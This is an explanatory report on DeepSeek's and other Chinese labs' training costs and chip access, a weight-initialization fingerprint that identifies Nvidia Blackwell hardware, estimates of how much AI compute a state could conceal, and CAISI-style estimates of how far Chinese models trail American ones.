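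DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is the price of renting chips for one training run of V3. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, checked the figure soon after R1's release. DeepSeek had reported that 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, to process each trillion tokens (the word fragments a model is trained on). V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's own total, which includes some short later stages, was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.58 million.

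Epoch then worked out whether that much computing could have produced V3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the run needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek used about 23% of its chips' computing capacity in the reported hours. Epoch thought this made the cost, if anything, surprisingly high. Its explanation was that V3 divides its work among many specialized sub-networks on different chips, which then spend a lot of time exchanging data. Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computing and scored lower, but it lacked several of V3's design improvements. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs.

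This checked whether DeepSeek's numbers agreed with each other and with what engineers know about training. Outsiders could confirm V3's size from its published files, but Epoch had to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and the length of the run. If the company had secretly used twice as many tokens, the published calculation would have given the same result.

R1's extra training cost much less. Epoch estimated it at about $1 million, but the estimate was very uncertain because DeepSeek hadn't said how many answers the model generated at each step. DeepSeek put it at $294,000 in a September 2025 *Nature* paper. Some headlines then gave this as the cost of R1, but it leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 started from.

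The largest estimate came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, January 31, 2025) put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's final training run | Research, failed experiments, salaries, buying the chips |
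| $294,000 | Chip time for turning V3 into R1 | V3 itself, and the same items as above |
| $1.6 billion | Servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer | Salaries and the cost of running the servers |

The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be right, because the first is the cost of using chips for a training run and the second is the cost of owning the hardware. DeepSeek stated in its paper that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, pointed out at the time. In his view, a laboratory could train a model like R1 for $6 million only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters.

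A cheap training run is also weak evidence of how many chips a company owns. With 50,000 H800s running at the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have finished V3's main training run in a little over two days.

The original R1 paper didn't say how much compute the reasoning training had used. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left the number out because it would reveal more chips than the company's story suggested. DeepSeek published a number eight months later, and it was small. Someone who distrusts the company can reject that number too, but then nothing DeepSeek publishes could count as evidence against hidden chips.

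### Hopper chips and H100s

SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. It warned that this was not the same as having 50,000 H100s. It estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which implies that most of the other 30,000 were H20s, some perhaps still on order.

An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, a handicap when thousands of them train one model together. Nvidia cut the H20 back much further, to about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, though it has more memory and runs finished models well. Counted by arithmetic speed alone, SemiAnalysis's mixture is worth 10,000 + 10,000 + (0.15 × 30,000), or about 24,500 H100s, about half the number Wang described.

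The chips also differed in legal status. Nvidia had designed the H800 and the H20 for China. It could sell H800s there until October 2023, and could still sell H20s when R1 came out. Only the 10,000 H100s fit Wang's suggestion that DeepSeek was hiding chips it shouldn't have. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had a large cluster mainly because the American controls were slow, which left time to buy good chips legally. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, an older type, in 2021, before any restrictions.

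Since the two totals are the same, Wang may have heard an estimate of Hopper chips and repeated it as one of H100s. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind its numbers to clients, so most readers had to take its estimate on trust too. But it broke its total down by type of chip, which gave other analysts specific figures to dispute.

### Opposite conclusions from one model

If DeepSeek's account was true, export controls hadn't stopped a Chinese company from building a model to rival o1. Some people concluded that the controls were useless, but others disagreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that January that the controls mattered more than ever, because a company that gets so much from each chip would get even more from a larger supply.

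Wang's version could also support either policy. If one company had obtained 50,000 restricted chips, the government could enforce its rules better or decide that they were unenforceable. Washington therefore had to estimate how many more chips would get through without the controls and what Chinese laboratories would do with them, which the argument over DeepSeek's honesty did not address.

Investors sold Nvidia's shares because cheaper training seemed to reduce the need for chips, while Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for H100s and H200s and pushing up their prices. They also thought the surprise was overdone, because by common estimates the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling about fourfold every year, and V3 had caught up with GPT-4o, which was seven months old. They thought people noticed this time because the laboratory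 was Chinese.

Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment". Sputnik had helped set off fears of a missile gap, when analysts had to guess at the Soviet weapons themselves, whereas with R1 they had to guess only at the chips behind it.

### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3

Later accusations concerned newer chips. In December 2025 the technology site The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its next model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. It released V4 in April 2026, and US officials alleged that the company was using Blackwell chips, again without publishing technical evidence.

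In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off another fall in technology stocks. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing Blackwell GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Kratsios published no evidence, although its headline presents the accusation as fact.

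Fable had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but probably not for the long main run before that.

Officials and industry again drew opposite conclusions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese laboratories would be "on the table". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called open models like Kimi excellent and argued that cutting China off would only push it to develop its own chips and software.

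Even if a Chinese company used Blackwells, it might not have broken American law. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials in Washington worried that changes to the export rules in May 2025 had let Chinese companies buy Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries in other countries. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by China Money Network, said in November that the controls covered where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to chips in Malaysia.

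### How a finished model can reveal its chips

On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first detailed technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The paper used only the models' published weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Every weight needs a value before training starts. A generator produces these values from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same values. To save time, the chip divides the job among many parallel workers called threads. Each thread has its own list of values and fills positions in turn. If there are three threads, the first one fills positions 1, 4 and 7, but if there are four, it puts the same values in positions 1, 5 and 9. The arrangement therefore depends on how many threads there are.

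In PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI, the chip determines how many threads a large job gets: 2,048 for each of the chip's processing cores. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 active cores, so a large job gets 270,336 threads. Blackwell B200s and B300s have 148 cores, and GB200s and GB300s have 152.

Training then changes most of the weights, but some stay almost exactly at their starting values, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. Many others keep a faint statistical trace of where they started. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these surviving values and traces, then tested that combination on weights not used in the search (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*).

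With 6 trillion attempts, some wrong combinations will fit fairly well by luck. DePue estimated that the best lucky match would reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result is above random variation. The strongest evidence for each Blackwell model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, which makes coincidence an implausible explanation.

DePue also ran PyTorch on real chips. According to SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну* (2026), a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of starting values from DeepSeek's V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them down to the last bit, while an H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived in Kimi K3. *SeedPrints*, a separate study unrelated to hardware, also supports the idea that starting values leave lasting marks. It found that a model's seed gives it small biases that identify it even after training.

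DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and it agreed with the developer every time. With a sample of 24, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Checks on models from before Blackwell existed also can't show that the method recognizes a Blackwell chip. The most useful check is therefore Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia had said it used the GB200 for one phase of the model's training, and the method found 152 cores.

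### Six matches

Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell, and an earlier model from each company matched Hopper.

| Company | Latest model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Chips per training run, first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 and 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2,000–3,000 for K3 |
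| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, so the six matches probably come from five separate starts. The table leaves out an intermediate Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, which has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches a B200 or B300.

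Other Chinese companies' models showed no sign of Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained on other chips, had no Nvidia pattern. The method is much more convincing because it did not find Blackwells everywhere.

The chip counts come from a separate calculation and are much less certain. DePue took the amount of computing each model needed, assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for two to three months (less for V4-Flash), and worked out how many chips that would take. The same calculation for DeepSeek's V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 the company disclosed. But a laboratory whose chips ran at half the assumed speed would have needed twice as many, and some of the companies hadn't said how much text they trained on. K3 could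 have needed anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000 chips. Within days SecurityLab reported higher figures from the investigation, with about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro, and a total of 12,000 for the five runs (range 7,000 to 22,000).

DePue also tested whether the layouts could have come from AMD's MI300X, another chip that the United States restricts. It produces the same layouts when engineers configure it to use 148 or 152 cores. AMD and Nvidia chips carry out one calculation slightly differently, so some of the surviving values can be used to distinguish them. V4-Flash had 377 such values, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those, since a laboratory would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

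Others left out some of these reservations when they retold the story. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* says the patterns are consistent "only" with Blackwell, but mentions the AMD alternative two paragraphs later. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong and says Blackwell's use in China, in person or remotely, was already an open secret in the industry. DePue published code and samples so other researchers could repeat part of the work, but by November 16 no outsider had confirmed all of it, according to SecurityLab.

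### What the traces say about each accusation

The officials who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had access to Blackwells were very probably right. The evidence is especially good for DeepSeek, because DePue reproduced V4-Flash's starting values on a real Blackwell and ruled out the AMD alternative. The evidence for Moonshot is a little weaker. K3's 152-core pattern fits Kratsios's account of GB300s, but a GB200 would leave the same pattern.

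The claim that the companies also trained on Blackwells is an inference, since a laboratory can create the starting weights on one machine and move them to another. The inference is reasonable because a company with thousands of Blackwells would have little reason to use them for a brief first step and then switch to slower chips. But a company that had rented only a few Blackwells could have done that, and DePue's estimates of 500 to 3,000 chips per run would then be wrong.

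The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them, so they can't confirm The Information's account of dismantled servers or Kratsios's statement about Thailand, or show that anyone broke the law. Investigators would need serial numbers, rental contracts or customs records for that. K3's starting values also can't confirm or refute Kratsios's accusation about distillation, because copying from Fable would leave no trace in them.

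Wang's claim that DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s remains untested. V3 matches Hopper chips, but these include both the H800, which DeepSeek says it used, and the H100, which Wang said it was hiding. The two have the same number of active cores and leave the same pattern, so the result doesn't favor either account. The method also can't count how many chips a company owns, because it only identifies the type used. Even DePue's largest estimate for a DeepSeek run, 6,000 Blackwells, wouldn't show how many other chips DeepSeek kept in another building or used to serve customers.

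The 2026 findings show that DeepSeek could get restricted chips, which makes it somewhat more plausible that it had some H100s earlier. SemiAnalysis also believed it had H100s, but only a fifth as many as Wang claimed. In January 2025, it would have been prudent to plan for DeepSeek to obtain restricted chips within a year or two. But telling Congress that it already had 50,000 H100s would have been threat inflation, and the 2026 findings do not change that.

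DePue's method may work less well on future models. Now that it is public, a company that wants to hide its chips can create the starting weights on an old Hopper, or overwrite any unused weights before it publishes the model. It can also stop publishing weights. A Hopper pattern in a 2027 model will therefore be weaker evidence that its developer has no Blackwells than it was in the models DePue tested.

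## How much AI capability a state could conceal

An analyst can use traces in a model's weights to identify the type of chip that trained it, but not to work out how many more chips its developer or its government has. To put an upper limit on hidden capability, an analyst first counts the chips a state could possess, subtracts those that outsiders can account for, and works out how large a site could escape notice. The analyst then estimates how capable a model someone could build there. Nearly all the published figures concern China. Most are given in H100-equivalents, which convert every type of chip into Nvidia H100s according to its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

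### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, adds up four sources of supply, roughly to the end of 2025:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
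| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Estimates of legal imports are fairly certain because the sellers are public companies. Chinese chip makers disclose enough about their shipments for a rough count, though it is less clear how well their chips perform in practice. Smuggling is harder to estimate because smugglers disclose nothing. Zakaria's median for 2025 smuggling rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, because of a single case in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

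Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher smuggling total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that these cases cover about a quarter of the traffic. Epoch AI based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The known cases imply about 2.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents if the true share is 10% and about 350,000 if it is 80%, but both figures would be lower if some of the allegations are false.

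Epoch AI reached a similar answer with a second calculation, based on the number of Chinese dealers and their typical sales. But it took much of the method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute whose work Zakaria also built on. CNAS had estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would affect all three estimates. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

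The number of rented chips is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range that is wide mostly because cloud companies disclose so little. A secret state program would care who owns its chips, even if a commercial laboratory might not, because the owner can see how heavily a customer uses them and a foreign government can order the owner to cut that customer off.

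China had about two million H100-equivalents on its own soil at the end of 2025, including Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips but excluding rented ones. Outsiders know roughly who made or sold 1.4 million of them, and the known smuggling cases may cover another 280,000. That leaves about 380,000 that nobody has publicly accounted for, or 1.3 million if smuggling was at the top of the estimated range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar limit from worldwide production. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to an owner and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for worldwide.

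China's supply has grown since then, mainly from its own factories. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia, in its annual filing, described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, cites an estimate that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 is, that would add 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

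An analyst who ignores memory could reach much higher figures for Huawei. SemiAnalysis calculated that China could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if the factories made nothing else. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to keep Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Counting only the dies would repeat the mistake of the bomber gap, when analysts estimated the size of the Soviet fleet from factory floor space.

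A government can also order a well-known data center to run a secret job, leaving fewer chips for its ordinary customers, so the number of unaccounted-for chips isn't a firm limit on secret work. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that China's visible AI work needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the estimated supply. Each estimate could be off by a million or more, and Corvino acknowledged that their errors might cancel out, so comparing them couldn't reveal a secret job on 100,000 known chips.

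### The size of a hidden site

A state that concentrated its unaccounted-for chips in one place would need a building, a power supply and a lot of money. The requirements grow in proportion to the number of chips:

| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 MW | 150 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $250–500 million | $2.5–5 billion | $25–50 billion |
| Arithmetic operations in three months | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
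| Multiple of DeepSeek V3's training run | 8 | 80 | 800 |

The power figures follow *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Teague and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s alone draw about 70 megawatts (MW), and that the rest of the servers and the network equipment bring the total close to 150 MW. Epoch AI similarly assumes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

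In some of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, an H100 cost about $25,000 from the manufacturer and about $50,000 on the Chinese gray market. The building and its power supply would cost extra.

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it runs at 35% of that speed, as DePue assumed for the Chinese models, 10,000 of them complete

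10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

in 90 days. Larger clusters usually lose some efficiency, so the figure for a million chips is optimistic.

Even the smallest of these sites, with 10,000 H100s, could secretly train a model of about Kimi K3's size. Moonshot may have trained K3 on about 4,500 Blackwells, which have roughly as much computing power as 11,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed AI treaties that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations, and a site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ in about five weeks.

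Such a site uses an ordinary amount of power by industrial standards. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government data on 137 cryptocurrency mines that can draw a total of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, with the largest at 500 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a fifth as much as the average mine, and one with 100,000 needs twice as much. A million H100s would draw three times as much as the largest mine, and nearly a third as much as New York City, based on the comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Few industrial plants use that much. An aluminum smelter that makes a million tonnes a year, at about 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, draws about 1,600 MW, but it also takes in shiploads of ore and sends out metal, which a data center does not.

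The same compute needs less power each year. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, a site with compute equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 37 MW, half as much as an average cryptocurrency mine. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, so a program that had to use Huawei's chips would gain less.

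### Ways to find one

Satellite analysts recognize data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10,000-chip site fits in about 2,000 square meters, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In a test they cite, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, even though nobody is known to have tried to hide them.

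A state that wanted to hide a data center could put it underground, or in a factory that already has cooling towers. Teague and colleagues think either is likelier than a site on the seabed, which others had suggested as a way to evade a treaty. Microsoft's largest test capsule, which operated off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW, so a 150 MW cluster would need about 600 of them. Only the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-size submarines have shipyards suited to making the hulls. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that outsiders can track. Once the capsules were running, however, their heat would probably be undetectable from above except in calm, shallow water.

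Repairs are the worst problem for a data center on the seabed, and they matter on land too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. A secret site would therefore need technicians around the clock for months to replace broken parts and clean optical cables, and any of them could reveal it.

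Power records are less useful for detecting a state's data centers, because a state can keep its own utilities quiet or build a private power station. They are also weak evidence for small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, while about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. A government could spread 100,000 chips over twenty such sites and link them, though they would run more slowly. But it would then have to hide all twenty. If each site had an independent 5% chance of exposure, outsiders would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

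Supply records start out nearly complete, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and three companies make the memory. The records become less reliable as chips pass to resellers. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. An inventory like that can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. The records for Huawei's chips are in China.

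Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but warn that this figure depends on a single public analysis. If a state actively hides its sites, they think nobody can confidently rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit insiders, but Koopmanschap and Barten accept that public research can't measure how well they do it.

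Inspections could do much better if rivals agreed to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify rules on data centers within a few years, using monitoring hardware inside the buildings and a shared facility that both sides trust. Such an agreement covers declared sites more easily than hidden ones, however. War on the Rocks also argues that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt about cheating.

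### What several weak checks can do together

Suppose outsiders have five ways to look for a hidden site (satellite images, power data, supply records, staff and intercepted messages), and each would find 30% of such sites. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss a site is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they would find about 83% of sites.

Real checks tend to fail together, because one decision by the builder can defeat several of them. A tunnel under a military base hides the chips from satellites. The base's own generators keep the power use out of utility records, and the guards who keep visitors out also screen the technicians. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are careless and each check finds 55% of them, while the other half are well hidden and each check finds only 5%. Each check then finds 30% of sites overall. Five such checks together find 98% of the careless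 sites but only 23% of the well-hidden ones, or about 60% of the total. A planner who worries about a determined government should use the 23% figure.

If searchers have an independent 23% chance of discovering a hidden project each year, their chance of discovering it within three years is 54%. The chance grows more slowly if the searches fail for the same reason each year, such as a tunnel that satellites can't detect. In that case, a defector or a new kind of sensor would help more than another year of satellite photographs.

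Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of the five wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites, together they flag nearly 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so the checks would wrongly flag about 30 to 130 of them.

### What a chip count leaves out

A limit on chips does not by itself limit capability, because a laboratory with better methods can get more from the same hardware. Patel and colleagues cited a fourfold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, a laboratory whose secret methods were a year ahead of everyone else's would need only a quarter as many chips for the same results, and a lead of about 17 months would offset the sevenfold American advantage in compute that Dan Wang described.

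A few exceptional researchers can find such methods, and satellites won't detect their work. But the supply of chips limits researchers too, because they have to train many models to learn which ideas work. A small team with excellent judgment wastes fewer of these experiments, though it still has to test its best idea at full scale to know whether the idea works.

Distillation lets a laboratory catch up with less compute by copying what a rival has released, but it can't directly copy skills that the rival keeps private. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at most other tasks. That is plausible if Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable, because Fable passes some sensitive queries to a weaker model, so the copied answers would contain little of Fable's own hacking ability.

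Stealing the weights would remove the limit. A thief would get the whole model, perhaps before its release, and would need chips only to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model of that size would fit on about 40 chips. A shipping container with 100 chips could run it, and searches for large data centers would not find the container.

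### CAISI's eight-month estimate

Since chips don't determine capability, analysts also measure it directly by testing the models a rival has released. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and gives each model a single ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

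p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each of the five fields has equal weight.

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times better odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converted points into months by plotting the scores of each country's best models against their release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

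The margin of error was 28 points, or about two weeks of progress if the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months. The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were only two months old.

Public mathematics tests now barely separate the top models. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three of them, and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. Most of the gap between the two models comes from other tests. V4 Pro solved 46% of a largely secret set of reasoning puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 79%. On a private software test that CAISI wrote itself, they scored 44% and 78%. Private tests are better evidence in one respect, because developers can't train on the answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell further behind when Artificial Analysis gave private questions more weight. But outsiders can't check whether a secret test is fair, and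 CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. CAISI did, however, commit to its set of tests before seeing the results.

A single score hides differences between fields. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both, but the difference would matter to a military planner. Weighting the five fields differently would change the lag. CAISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on the longer tasks, which penalizes a model that would have succeeded with a higher limit. It estimated V4 Pro's score on one hacking test from only a subset of the tasks.

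### Newer models

Most later estimates are shorter than eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and at hacking matched a model released in February. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Earlier evidence also fits a narrowing lag. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model was weaker than even some older American models on long software and hacking tasks.

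Analysts disagreed more about Kimi K3, which appeared in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had cut the lag behind U.S. models to weeks, from a previous six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, and Fable had been public for just five weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more and guessed six, partly because Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, also suspected in *Import AI 465* (2026) that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks.

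The joint British and American test of K3 supports the skeptics, at least in hacking, the only field it covered. It did not estimate K3's lag in months. According to NIST, K3 did not take complete control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, although it finished the whole attack once in ten tries.

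EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model on one private index within 93 days.

| Chinese model | Source of estimate | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own benchmarks | Overall | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | 8 months |
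| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| Both | UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Fedasiuk | Overall | Weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | Overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | EconoTimes | Overall | About 3 months |

Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the public lag. The shorter estimates depend mostly on public benchmarks, where V4 Pro and K3 both looked stronger than in independent tests.

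### The gap between internal and public models

All these estimates compare release dates, but a laboratory has a model before it releases it. The lag between the best internal models of the two countries is

internal lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay,

where each delay is the time from a model's first internal use to its release. If both countries hold their models back equally long, the internal lag equals the public one.

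In the United States, the delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it was about three and a half months for Claude Mythos Preview and about seven months for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released the following March. Both models are famous, and companies may release less important ones much faster.

How much capability an internal model adds depends on the skill. CAISI tested Mythos Preview while the public could not use it. On a test of developing software attacks, it scored 57%. GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Someone who saw only the public models would have missed nearly half of the American lead over GLM-5.2. On CAISI's private software test, however, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost level, at 80% and 78%.

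The Chinese delay is harder to estimate. If Moonshot distilled Fable, as it has been accused of doing, it must have finished K3 within the five weeks after Fable's release. A company with a better model in reserve would also have had a commercial reason to release it, though it might have lacked the chips to serve customers. A delay of about a month therefore seems likely for a commercial laboratory, but a secret government program might never release anything.

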